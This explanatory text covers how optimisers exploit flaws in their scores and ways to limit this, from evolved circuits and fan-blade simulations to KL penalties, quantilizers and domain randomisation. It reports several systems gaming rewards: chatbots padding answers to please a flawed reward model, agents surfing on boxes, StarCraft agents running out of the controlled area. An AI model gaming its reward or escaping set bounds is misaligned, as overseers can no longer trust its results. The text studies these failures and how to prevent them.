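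Narrow tests make exploitation more likely because an exploit only has to work under the tested conditions. A wing tuned to Mach 0.75 loses its advantage at other speeds. One of the flawed traffic rewards measured speed only near the merge, and the true reward dropped in that case too. But a narrow test can still produce a solution that works more broadly. Thompson scored his circuit on just two tones, but it also handled a wide range of other frequencies.

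A search finds an exploit much faster if partial versions of it also raise the score. Suppose an exploit needs three independent settings to be right, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000. A random search will find all three together about once in a billion candidates. If each correct setting raises the score by itself, a search that keeps each one it finds needs only about 3,000 tries. Thompson's search made no progress with his early threshold score, which gave no credit for slight differences.

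A search doesn't need such a path when the faulty region is large. Feldt's search found landings that scored as perfect almost immediately, presumably because many violent settings overflowed the counter. An engineer can check for a large faulty region with little computation by scoring a few thousand random candidates and inspecting the best ones.

The competition from honest solutions matters too. The Minecraft agent that could already make real tools ignored the recipe-book bug that had trapped a less skilled version. Similarly, the 2024 work on direct alignment found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the pull of such features with a formula:

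r = αq + (1 − α)s

In this formula r is the learned reward, q is the true probability that people accept the answer, s is a feature that wrongly raises the reward, and α is the weight on q (unrelated to the α in the curves above). If α = 0.8, an answer that 60% of people would accept, with s = 0, scores 0.48, while one that only 50% would accept, with s at its maximum of 1, scores 0.60. Adding length is usually much easier than finding a more acceptable answer, so the search will tend to add length first.

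But an exploit that is hard to find may appear later in training. The hide-and-seek agents learned to build forts and use ramps long before any of them surfed on a box. The absence of exploits early in training is therefore weak evidence that a much longer run will have none.

### Reasons to expect less of it

Exploitation is far from inevitable. Robotics teams routinely train walking controllers in simulators and run them successfully on real machines, and aircraft makers fly wings that optimisers helped to shape. These successes are weaker evidence of what a search would do without safeguards, because the teams usually vary the simulator's details, restrict the designs, or test and repair until the result works.

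An exploit can also exist without being worth using. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score unusually high. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chatbot's ordinary answers. But the chatbot had only about an e⁻¹³⁴⁰ probability of producing that string. Training it to give the string 1% of the time would mean a KL divergence of about 13, more than choosing the best of 60,000 answers, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02. Selecting good ordinary answers would raise the score much more for the same KL divergence. They couldn't search all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so a more useful one may exist.

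The strongest reason for caution about the frightening examples is that collections of them don't show how many projects they were drawn from. The number of cases in a collection is the number of projects, times the share in which exploitation happened, times the chance that a case was noticed, written down and chosen. Suppose a collection contains 20 cases from a field with 10,000 projects. Exploitation might have happened in 20% of the projects, with one case in 100 reaching the collection, or in 0.2% of them, with every case included. The collection would look the same, but exploitation in a new project would be 100 times as likely at the higher rate.

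Sixteen of the 26 accounts that Dharna and colleagues collected had not been documented before, so the chance that a case is written down is probably low, which raises the estimate of how likely exploitation is. Editors who prefer astonishing stories select the most surprising cases, so the typical unpublished case is probably duller and easier to fix than the published ones. Pan and colleagues report a rate of five in nine, but they deliberately made those nine rewards faulty, so the rate should not be applied to rewards in general.

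Collections still help engineers learn which faults to look for. An engineer who has read about Feldt's landings will check for overflow regardless of the base rate.

### A worked example: the fan blade

Suppose a small company wants an efficient plastic blade for a ventilation fan. Its simulator computes the airflow around a rigid blade, and a search will try 100,000 shapes, scoring each by its efficiency at one speed. The engineers have built 20 blades and compared their efficiencies with the simulator's predictions. The blades' true efficiencies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point.

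If both are normal and independent, the winner of 100,000 random candidates should score about 13.9 points above average. Error makes up a tenth of the variance, so it will account for about 1.4 of those points. By this calculation there is little to worry about, because the company still gets a blade about 12.5 points better than average.

However, a sample of 20 blades is unlikely to reveal rare errors. A fault that affects one shape in 1,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing among them, while 100,000 random shapes would include about 100 examples. So the engineers go through the details that the simulator omits, such as blade bending and air humidity.

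| | Bending | Humidity |
|---|---|---|
| Can the search affect it? | yes, it can make blades as thin as 0.3 mm | no |
| How large is the error? | unknown below 1.5 mm, the thinnest blade built; possibly huge | small, and nearly the same for every blade |
| Would the score reveal it? | no, the simulated blade is rigid | no |
| Do small steps lead there? | yes, each slightly thinner blade scores slightly better | no |
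| Is it easier than good design? | yes, it takes one number, while the twist and curve take 30 | no |

The engineers can safely leave humidity out of the simulation, because it hardly affects which blade performs best. If they also leave out bending, the search will very probably return a blade close to 0.3 mm thick, which the real airflow will bend out of shape. A probability of 80 or 90% seems reasonable, though there is no record of similar projects to check it against. The engineers can learn more by making one 0.3 mm blade and running it in the fan before they start the search.

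## Limiting what the search can build and how hard it searches

An easier remedy than improving the simulator is for the fan company to forbid the search to try blades thinner than 1.5 millimetres, the thinnest its engineers have built and measured. The winning blade will probably be close to that limit. It will score lower than a 0.3-millimetre blade, but the real fan's performance should be close to the simulated score.

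Such a limit takes a condition the model needs to be valid and makes it a rule about what the search may build. It works no matter how many candidates the search tries, as long as the rule excludes the whole region where the model fails.

### Rules that keep a circuit digital

Chip designers have worked with such rules for decades. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1995) explains that a simplified model lets a designer ignore some properties of the hardware only if something stops those properties from affecting the result. For example, a digital designer can treat transistors as switches only if each transistor is fully on or off except while it is switching, and the rest of the circuit does not respond to what happens during the transition.

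Thompson's task was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. A designer with a clock that ticks 40,000 times a second could count the ticks between one jump of the tone and the next. The count would be 20 for the slow tone and 2 for the fast one, so a count above 4 would mean the slow tone. The gates react in about 5 nanoseconds and have 25,000 nanoseconds to settle between ticks, so warming the chip or replacing it with another of the same type makes practically no difference.

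Each of the usual design rules would have excluded something that an evolved circuit did:

| Design rule | Evolved behaviour | Why the rule excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage elements read signals only at clock edges | Thompson's tone circuit measured long intervals without a clock | Exact gate delays no longer affect the output |
| Every feedback loop passes through a clocked storage element | An evolved 4 kHz oscillator combined two much faster oscillations | The fast oscillations need loops that run freely |
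| Every input connects to a gate's output or to the circuit's own supply | Layzell's radio used an open switch; his inverter reached 0 volts through an oscilloscope | Both connections break the rule |
| Modules affect each other only through declared signals | Clamping an unconnected cell badly degraded the tone circuit | Such a cell may not contribute to the result |

The rule about modules is not enough on its own, because no rule about a diagram can stop a cell from disturbing its neighbours through the power wiring. Digital circuits tolerate the disturbance because it is usually smaller than the voltage margin between a 0 and a 1, and because it has time to die away before the next clock edge. On a badly laid out chip the disturbance could be larger, and the circuit would then fail despite obeying every rule in the table.

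Restricting a search to reliable parts is not enough either. Layzell considered allowing evolution only temperature-insensitive parts, but pointed out that the gates on Thompson's chip already had a normal commercial temperature range. The circuit evolved from them worked perfectly over only about 10 degrees. The rules therefore have to cover how parts are connected as well as which parts are allowed.

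How an engineer enforces a rule also matters. Each switch on Layzell's board could carry only about 25 milliamperes, and many possible circuits would have destroyed one. Layzell prevented this by using a 2.5-volt supply. Any short circuit had to pass through at least two switches of 50 ohms or more, so the total resistance was at least 100 ohms and the current couldn't exceed 25 milliamperes. He didn't trust himself to list all the dangerous circuits in software, and a limiter on the total current would have rejected many harmless ones.

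### Limits on shapes and actions

Structural engineers impose similar rules, such as a filter that blurs a checkerboard of solid and empty cells into an even grey, which represents intermediate density. Many programs also give half-dense material only an eighth of the full stiffness for half the weight, so grey regions score badly, which steers the search away from them.

The engineer should set the blur radius in millimetres rather than elements, because a radius set in elements shrinks, and the rule weakens, whenever someone refines the grid. A minimum thickness for struts and walls has a similar effect and also keeps the part within what the factory can make. Both limits exclude some fine structures that would have worked.

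In reinforcement learning, the designer can restrict the agent's actions. Suppose a simulator leaves out the 20 milliseconds that a real motor takes to respond. An agent could learn a gait that reverses each joint every 5 milliseconds, which the real robot could not follow. If the agent can choose a new command only every 100 milliseconds, the missing delay matters much less. If the agent chooses from a list of actions, the program can set the probability of any forbidden action to zero.

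A sequence of permitted actions can still reach a forbidden state. The StarCraft agents that ran out of the controlled area presumably did so with ordinary movement orders, so removing individual actions would not have stopped them. The designer has to limit which states the agent can reach, which is harder to specify than a list of permitted actions.

### Thompson's case against the rules

Thompson thought that a search on real hardware could do without the digital rules. He argues that designing his tone circuit on paper would require equations for how every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it interacts. Nobody can do this, so designers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat the process at larger scales. Evolution doesn't need a simplified description like this, because it tests each change on the chip and keeps it if the chip does better. Rules that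 keep the description accurate then only reduce the number of circuits evolution can find, and they may exclude the most economical one.

His best evidence is a robot called Mr Chips, which had to stay away from the walls of an empty room. It had one sonar pointing left, one pointing right, and a motor for each wheel. A conventional design would use timers to measure the echoes, a central controller to choose the speeds, and further circuits to drive the motors. Thompson and colleagues left these out and connected the sonars and motors directly to a circuit with 32 bits of memory. The search could set the bits, the clock's frequency, and whether each signal waited for the clock. After 35 generations, the robot avoided the walls well, both in simulation and in the real room.

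In the researchers' control experiments, all three runs failed when every signal had to wait for the clock. When no signal could wait for it, three runs each produced a recognisable wall-avoider, though a much worse one. The controller they analysed in detail had a 9 Hz clock, which governed both motor outputs but neither sonar input. These results support letting the search choose where to use a clock more than they support removing clocks.

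Each condition had only three runs, and the clocked circuits were as tiny as the others. A clocked design with timers and motor drivers could surely have steered the robot. The failures are evidence that a clocked design would need more parts, which is the modest form of Thompson's claim about savings.

The tone circuit is weaker evidence of a saving. It uses 32 cells, and Thompson thinks it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same problem, though he admits a genius might prove him wrong. But his version of the problem doesn't allow a clock. The design that counts clock ticks would need perhaps two dozen cells, by a rough count, plus a clock, which most digital equipment already contains.

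The usual reply to Thompson is that the saving makes circuits less robust and harder to understand. An example of Layzell's shows how leaving out components can itself make a circuit fragile. The BC109, a common transistor, has a typical gain of 350, but individual ones range from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of a particular transistor can build an amplifier around it with two resistors, but the amplifier fails if someone fits another BC109. A version that works with any BC109 needs about four times as many external components. If a search tests its circuits on a single transistor, the extra components do not improve a circuit's score.

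According to Layzell, the tone circuit works over a range of ±5 °C, while most commercial chips work over about ±60 °C. Tech Briefs, an engineering magazine, describes an AND gate evolved for 27 °C. It gave a false response that grew as it was heated to 180 °C, and engineers had to evolve another gate for the higher temperature. The slow oscillator that Thompson and colleagues evolved in simulation depended on the exact values of its 100 gate delays. When they drew new delays from the same range, it did no better than a random circuit.

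The loss of understanding is harder to measure. Layzell describes a loudspeaker filter that John Koza evolved in simulation. Engineers normally build separate filters for the low and high notes, so a technician can repair one without thinking about the other, but Koza's circuit has many connections between the two halves.

Some evidence about robustness also supports Thompson. Mr Chips kept working fairly well when the researchers inverted single bits of its memory, one at a time. They then made one damaging fault permanent, and ten more generations restored the population's performance. They don't know how much of the tolerance came from evolution and how much from the circuit's architecture. If evolution did contribute, it was probably because its mutations also invert single bits, so the search had been testing for this fault but not for heat.

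No one in these experiments required a constrained and an unconstrained circuit to work over the same range of temperatures and then compared their sizes. Until someone does, the digital rules look worth the limits they impose for any circuit that people will copy, repair or use outside a laboratory. For a single device in a room with a steady temperature, Thompson may well be right.

### Stopping early

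Design rules require someone to know where the model fails. An engineer who doesn't know this can still reduce search pressure, most simply by trying fewer candidates.

Suppose a search draws n candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. If the harm that the score leaves out is never negative, the harm from the winner can't exceed the total from all n candidates, which averages n times the harm from a single draw. The best of 100 therefore has an expected harm at most 100 times that of a random candidate, however misleading the score is.

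Stopping early also keeps much of the gain, because the best of many normally distributed draws improves slowly as draws are added. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that this limits even a perfect judge of the candidates, whose average gain is about 2.5 standard deviations with 100 candidates and 4.9 with a million. Going from 100 candidates to a million therefore only about doubles the gain, but it raises the upper bound on the harm ten-thousandfold.

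Evolution and gradient descent build on earlier results, so this guarantee doesn't cover them. An engineer using these methods needs a second measurement that isn't used in the score. The fan company could build the current best blade after every 10,000 shapes and stop when the measured efficiency falls. With language models, the true reward often rises and then falls as optimisation continues, so there is a best time to stop.

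Sometimes there is no such moment. Feldt's search found aircraft landings with crushing forces almost at once, and Thompson's circuits departed from the digital description long before they could distinguish the tones.

### A penalty on distance from a trusted start

Developers of chatbots usually add a penalty to the score instead of relying on a stopping time. They start from a model π₀ whose behaviour they more or less trust, and train a new model π to maximise

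E[U(π)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where U is the reward model's score, KL is the distance between the two models' answers, and β sets the price of distance. As Kwa and colleagues explain, the main purpose is to keep the answers similar to those on which the reward model was trained, where its errors should be small. The penalty is a validity condition in a soft form, since the new model may leave the trusted region if the score pays for it.

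The best possible solution gives each answer x the probability

π(x) = π₀(x) × exp(U(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores higher than another by β, its odds against the other grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives a small example. A model gives each of two ordinary answers 49% of the time and a strange one 2% of the time. People would accept the ordinary answers with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, and the strange one with probability 0.4. A flawed reward model scores the three answers 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, in that order, so the strange answer gets the highest score by a small margin.

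Without training, the average acceptability is 0.74. With β = 0.03, it rises to 0.86, because the model mostly stops giving the mediocre answer and gives the strange one only 7% of the time. With β = 0.01, the strange answer's share is 23% and the average falls to 0.78. With β = 0.001, the model gives the strange answer almost every time, and the average is 0.40. A moderate penalty is better than either extreme, but nobody can find the right β from the flawed scores alone.

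In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was much like stopping training early.

The penalty has a worse weakness when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose again that an error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The starting model then gives an answer with an error above 10,000 about once in 10¹² answers. If training raises this to once in 1,000, the average score rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about

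0.001 × log(0.001 / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.02

With errors above a million, an average gain of 10 requires such an answer only once in 100,000 times, and the KL divergence is even smaller, at about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues use this to prove that the average score can grow without limit while the KL divergence shrinks to zero and the true quality stays the same. They add that real training may not reach such a solution, and that an upper limit on the reward would prevent it.

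*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a reward of this kind, though for other reasons. It replaces each score with its rank among the starting model's answers to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1, so an extreme error can do no more than move an answer to first place. The ranks also make β easier to interpret. With β = 0.01, only the top 5% of answers become more likely than before, and with β = 0.001 only the top 1%. When the ranks are evenly spread, the formula for π(x) also implies that no answer can become more than about 1/β times as likely as it was.

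### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has such a limit built in from the start. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where she worked, illustrates the problem by describing a program whose only task is to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts with a base distribution D, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a competent human trader, would take each action. It ranks the actions by score and keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction q of the probability in D. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to D. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes this as a compromise between imitation and optimisation. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the trader, and as q approaches 0, its choice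 approaches the highest-scoring action that the trader might take.

Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and c(a) the hidden cost of that action, which is never negative. Discarding the other actions multiplies the probability of each remaining one by 1/q, so for every action

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

If one multiplies both sides by c(a) and adds up over all actions, the result is

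expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and the trader causes one in every 1,000 trades, so the base expected cost is 0.001. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. Of every 1,000 typical trades, the quantilizer picks at random from the ten with the highest scores. In the worst case, the trade that causes a crash is among those ten and has a one in ten chance of being picked. A program that always took the highest-scoring trade might cause a crash every time. With q = 0.001, the bound is 1, which doesn't rule out a crash every time either.

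Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better guarantee of this kind. If a strategy makes any action more than 1/q times as likely as it originally was, that action could be the source of all the hidden harm.

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. Being 95% confident that a trader causes fewer than one crash per 1,000 trades requires a record of about 3,000 trades without a crash. For circuits, the base would have to be something like the designs that competent engineers draw. Thompson's random strings of bits would be useless as a base because hardly any describe a circuit that obeys the digital rules.

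The bound also assumes that the score is never lower than an action's true value. If the hidden part can be a benefit of up to b, Carey's version of the guarantee adds b(1 − q)/q to the possible loss. With q = 0.01 and b = 0.001, the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.2. If hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee. The trader's record may look harmless only because large unrecorded benefits in low-scoring trades offset severe harm in high-scoring ones, and the quantilizer discards the low-scoring trades. In that case, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

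Quantilizing each action separately gives less protection over long sequences of actions. Suppose an exploit takes three unusual steps, each of which the trusted person takes once in 100 times. That person would stumble on the exploit once in a million attempts. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 could complete it every time, because it can make each step 100 times more likely. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over whole plans.

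Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading scores. In one, a hopping robot was meant to travel forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. In another, a car had to reach a finish line but was scored for staying far to the right. In the third, a pinball game, players could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring part of a set of human demonstrations.

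The quantilizers beat the ordinary reinforcement learners on true performance in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, they did substantially better only with the hopping robot and q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of those two was pinball, the only task to which the guarantee applies, but the guarantee only limits the damage and doesn't promise an improvement. The amount of data may also have mattered, since there were 3,835 demonstrations of hopping but only 380 pinball games, which gave a quantilizer with q = 0.1 just 38 games to learn from.

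In a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, one participant calls the question of how to train a quantilizer an open problem. A language model can approximate one without further training by drawing 1,000 answers and returning a random one of the ten with the highest scores. This limits expected harm to 100 times that of a single ordinary answer, but takes 1,000 times as much computing. Returning the best of 100 answers gives the same limit with a tenth of the computing. If scores are normally distributed, this method's average score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 2.7 for a true quantilizer.

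## Varying the omitted details during training

An engineer can change the conditions under which the search scores its candidates, rather than restrict the search itself as design rules and quantilizers do. This method, called randomisation, varies omitted details from trial to trial so that a solution can't depend on them. If the laboratory is warm in one trial and cold in the next, a circuit that works only in a warm room loses points in the cold trials, and the search tends to drop it. The engineer only needs to know that temperature might matter, not how a circuit might use the warmth.

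### How variation changes the ranking

The improvised timer lights its lamp once a resistor is warm enough. Suppose its designers want a delay of 7 seconds and score it 10 points minus one for each second of error, with a minimum of zero. At 25 °C, the lamp comes on after 7 seconds, and the timer scores 10. At 45 °C, the resistor has to warm by only 40 degrees instead of 60, which takes about 3.5 seconds. At 0 °C, the lamp never comes on.

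A rival design compares the warm resistor with a second one of the same type, which carries too little current to heat up. Room temperature affects both resistors equally, so the comparison doesn't change and this design's lamp always comes on after 8 seconds.

| Room temperature | Original timer | Timer with a second resistor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 | 9 |
| 25 °C | 10 | 9 |
| 45 °C | 6.5 | 9 |
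| Average | 5.5 | 9 |

A search that runs only at 25 °C returns the original timer. If the three temperatures are equally likely, it returns the rival.

In general, let S(x, ξ) be the score of design x when the omitted details have the values ξ, and let p be the distribution from which the engineer draws those values. Randomisation looks for the design with the highest expected score,

max over x of E[S(x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p

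while the worst-case version looks for the design whose lowest score is highest:

max over x of (min over ξ of S(x, ξ))

The average score and the worst score can favor different timers. If the room is at freezing point in 1% of trials and at 25 °C in the rest, the original timer averages 9.9 and beats the rival's 9, though its worst score is zero. The rival wins on average only if more than 10% of trials are cold. A car maker who can't accept any dead timers should therefore use the worst case or make cold trials much more common than cold days. But with the worst case, one absurd entry on the list of conditions can determine the whole design.

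A real search also has to estimate either quantity from only a few trials per candidate. If each candidate gets ten trials and each trial has a 1% chance of being cold, about 90% of evaluations contain no cold trial.

### Noise that is always there

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding plenty of random noise to a simulator gives the same protection. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across. They built a careful simulation from measurements of its motors and sensors, then evolved small neural networks for two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp. For each task they did five runs without noise, five with the amount of noise measured on the real robot, and five with double that amount. They then loaded the networks onto the robot and scored out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

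| Noise in the simulation | Match when avoiding obstacles | Match when seeking the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Doubled | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The researchers assigned the marks themselves, and each average covers only five networks, so the exact numbers are weak evidence. Two individual failures are more informative because the researchers could explain them.

One network from a noise-free simulation run scored well by driving around the room with turns of exactly 90 degrees. The real robot never turns exactly 90 degrees, so it drifted off this path. The network was also "blind" on one side, which hadn't mattered in the simulation, and the robot ran into things.

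The other failure came from a run with doubled noise. The network used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, the light reaching the sensors was too weak for the network to register both at once. In the simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised the two readings, and the robot moved forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp, and sometimes backed into the rear wall. It scored 2 out of 10 for how well its behaviour matched the simulation.

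This is error exploitation, and the error was the noise the researchers had added. Each reading was unpredictable, but the amount of noise was the same in every trial, so a network could depend on that amount.

### Jakobi's minimal simulations

In *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis*, Jakobi (1997) concluded that a simulator should vary between trials as well as within them. He wanted a faster alternative to evolving robots in the real world, where one published experiment on obstacle avoidance had taken 65 hours to run 100 generations. He also doubted that making simulators more accurate would solve the problem, because they would always leave something out.

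His starting point is that a simulator has to be accurate only about the things a controller relies on. He calls these the base set. Everything else that the program has to contain in order to run, such as an arbitrary length for a corridor, is an implementation aspect. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a base set of interactions between the robot and its surroundings that is sufficient for the behaviour, and model it.
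2. Find every implementation aspect and change it at random from trial to trial, by so much that the only practical strategy is to ignore it.
3. Change the base set slightly from trial to trial as well, enough to cover the likely errors in the model.

A controller that uses an implementation aspect does well in some trials and badly in others, which lowers its average score across trials. The third step deals with errors in the model of the base set, which is never exactly right. A controller that copes with slightly different versions of the base set should also cope with the real one. Jakobi treats noise the same way. The simulation should include it, but its level should change between trials.

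He tested the method on a task that requires some memory. A Khepera drives up the stem of a T-shaped maze and passes a light shining from the left or the right. At the junction it has to turn towards the side where the light was.

The simulation was crude. It had about 300 lines of code and two tables with a total of 152 entries, and it ignored momentum. It also contained no T-junction. Instead, the virtual robot drove along one straight corridor, and after a certain distance the program rotated it 90 degrees and moved it to the middle of a second one. The wall ahead and the open space on both sides were then correct, but the simulated robot had an unbroken wall behind it, where a real robot would have the corridor it had just left.

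Jakobi classed that back wall as an implementation aspect. When the sensors detected it, they gave their maximum reading in some trials, a low reading in others, and random values in others, so a controller could succeed reliably only by using the wall in front. The corridors' width varied from 13 to 23 centimetres, and the first corridor's length from 40 to 60 centimetres. If that length had been fixed, a controller could presumably have turned after a set time without sensing the junction. The length of the lit stretch and the robot's starting angle also varied.

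According to Jakobi, controllers that were reliable in this simulation were also extremely robust in the real maze. He reports the same for a second robot, which used a camera to tell a triangle from a square under very noisy conditions and steer towards the triangle. Both tasks are fairly simple, but the results are good evidence for the surprising part of his claim, that a simulation can be badly wrong about something without harming transfer, provided it is wrong in a different way each time.

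Varying the omitted details can make the search harder. An inaccurate simulator needs more variation, and with too much of it no reliable controller evolves. Jakobi also warns that an engineer too keen to save computing time may class so many features of the simulation as implementation aspects that the task becomes impossible. Both failures are at least obvious before anyone builds a robot, whereas the jittering light-seeker looked nearly perfect until it ran on a real one.

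### Several chips at once

The same idea applies to hardware. Thompson planned to make circuits like his tone discriminator more robust by testing each candidate on about ten chips of the same type from different batches. He would hold the chips at different temperatures with electric heat pumps and vary their supply voltages. A candidate's score would depend on how well it did across all these conditions. Since the chips could run in parallel, the search would take no longer than before. He was hopeful partly because the original circuit had adapted so easily to a new part of the chip.

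Thompson tried a smaller version, which Gordon and Bentley describe in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field. He listed the conditions that affected the circuit: temperature, power supply, differences in manufacture, packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and position on the chip. He then let the final population of the original experiment evolve further on five chips held at the limits of these conditions. Some robustness evolved in four of the five cases.

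That result is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee that the circuits work everywhere between the limits. Even if each of the seven conditions had only two extremes, there would be 128 combinations, and five chips can cover only five of them. A circuit that works on many chips can also still depend on effects outside the digital description, because testing on several chips only removes dependence on what differs between them. If every chip of a type couples neighbouring cells through the power wiring, for example, a search can use that coupling on all of them.

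### Scoring in simulation and on a chip

A circuit that must work both in a simulator and on a chip can't rely on such a coupling unless the simulator includes it. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen (2000), in *Mixtrinsic Evolution*, used this to address two opposite problems at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Circuits evolved in simulation often failed on the chip, and circuits evolved on the chip often failed in simulation. Gordon and Bentley note that analogue simulators often allow extremely high currents, a common reason for the first problem, and that John Koza's group couldn't build many of its evolved circuits because they relied on such currents.

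The experiments used a chip of programmable transistors, and the task was to evolve an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. About 20 runs used only the simulator, and about 20 used only the chip. Of the two best circuits from simulation, the higher-scoring one failed on the chip, while the other worked. A circuit evolved on the chip gave the wrong response in the simulator.

The researchers then tried two kinds of mixed scoring, with five runs each. In the first, every candidate ran both in the simulator and on the chip and received the average of the two scores. In the second, a coin toss decided where each candidate ran. When tested in both places, the six best circuits of the last generation each behaved similarly in the simulator and on the chip.

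Mixed scoring works against both kinds of exploitation. A circuit that exploits an error in the simulator fails on the chip, and a circuit that uses an effect missing from the simulator fails in simulation. The circuits that pass both tests can be analysed, so an engineer can simulate one at untested temperatures and have some reason to believe the result. Stoica and colleagues see this as the main advantage over Thompson's plan, which they consider too expensive for anything except simple circuits. But mixed scoring also gives up the savings that Thompson wanted from unmodelled physics.

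Taking the lower of the two scores is safer than averaging them. A circuit that scores 1.0 in simulation and 0.5 on the chip averages 0.75, which ranks it above a circuit that scores 0.7 in both. Using the lower score reverses that order.

The team also reversed the method, rewarding circuits for scoring high on the chip and low in simulation. In preliminary experiments, this produced circuits that worked on the chip but failed in the simulator. An engineer could use such circuits to find out what a simulator lacks.

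Variation isn't always necessary. In *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation* (2004), Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues evolved a gate that switches between two logic functions when its supply voltage changes, and had it manufactured. The search used only the nominal voltages and one temperature, but in later tests the design worked with the supply 10% too high or too low, and at both −20 °C and 200 °C. However, the researchers had allowed inputs to connect only to the control terminals of transistors, a design rule that keeps a circuit from drawing much current from whatever drives it.

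### Domain randomisation in robotics

Robotics researchers now call this approach domain randomisation. Josh Tobin and colleagues popularised the name in 2017 with a neural network that found objects in camera images. They trained it entirely on simulated images, which they did not try to make realistic, and varied the colours, textures, lighting and camera position from image to image. In Jakobi's terms, the shape of the objects was the base set, and their surface was an implementation aspect. On real images the network located simple objects to within about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot arm using it picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

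OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) applied randomisation to physics as well as appearance. A conventional program chose the moves, and a neural network trained in simulation had to carry them out with a five-fingered hand. The simulation varied the size of the cube, the friction of the fingers and many other quantities. Training started with a single setting and widened a range whenever the network did well at its edge. This avoids the problem Jakobi warned about, where the search faces so much variation at the start that it makes no progress. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts at scrambles of average difficulty and 20% of attempts at the hardest ones.

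The hand dropped the cube or got stuck in most of its other attempts, so randomisation had not removed the difference between simulation and reality. Later projects often combine randomisation with better measurement. In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids*, Toru Lin and colleagues (2025) automatically adjusted the simulator to match their robot before training the robot to grasp objects, lift boxes and pass things from one hand to the other. When the simulator is more accurate to begin with, its details can be randomised over narrower ranges.

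### What variation misses

The most serious weakness is that nobody can vary a detail they haven't thought of. Stoica and colleagues found several examples among their own evolved gates. They had tested one OR gate, whose output is 1 unless both inputs are 0, with the four input combinations in a single order that began with two zeros. In that order, a correct output rises once and never falls. The evolved gate's output fell very slowly, which the test could not detect or penalise. They recommend testing every transition that matters.

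A NAND gate from the same group worked when its inputs changed within microseconds but gave wrong answers when they changed over seconds. Some of the group's fast circuits depended on stored charge and worked only if the next input arrived before the charge leaked away. Human designers assume that a logic gate should also work when its inputs change slowly, so nobody had included this requirement in the score. An AND gate produced a good signal when driving a fixed test load but a degraded one when driving a copy of itself, as it would have to in a real circuit.

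Errors in the simulator's arithmetic are even easier to overlook. An engineer can randomise a simulated spring's mass and stiffness, but Euler's method will still add energy to it in every trial, so a creature that swims by twitching remains reliable. Jakobi's second step requires that the different versions of an implementation aspect have nothing in common, and here they all share the same fault. Alternating between two update rules would expose the fault.

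Even if training varies every detail the model omits, the real value of a detail may lie outside the range used. Suppose an engineer varies 20 independent quantities, and each range has a 95% chance of containing the real value. The chance that all 20 do is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If each range has a 99% chance, it is about 82%. A solution may still work somewhat outside these ranges, but training didn't select for that.

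A controller trained on wide ranges can be too cautious, because if it can't tell which setting it is in, it has to act safely in all of them. For example, a wheeled robot taking a bend with a radius of 1 metre skids above a speed of √(μgr), where μ is the coefficient of friction, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r is the radius. If μ varies between 0.6 and 0.8 in training, the robot can safely take the bend at 2.4 metres per second. If the engineer lowers the bottom of the range to 0.2, the robot has to slow to 1.4 metres per second, even on a dry floor where μ is 0.8 and 2.8 metres per second would be safe.

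**Controllers that adapt.** A robot with memory can avoid this compromise by braking gently before the bend, sensing how much the wheels slip, and choosing its speed accordingly. Randomised training favours this strategy because it scores better on average than always driving slowly. OpenAI's network had memory and apparently did something similar. It turned the cube faster as a trial went on, and when the researchers erased its memory partway through, it slowed down and then recovered.

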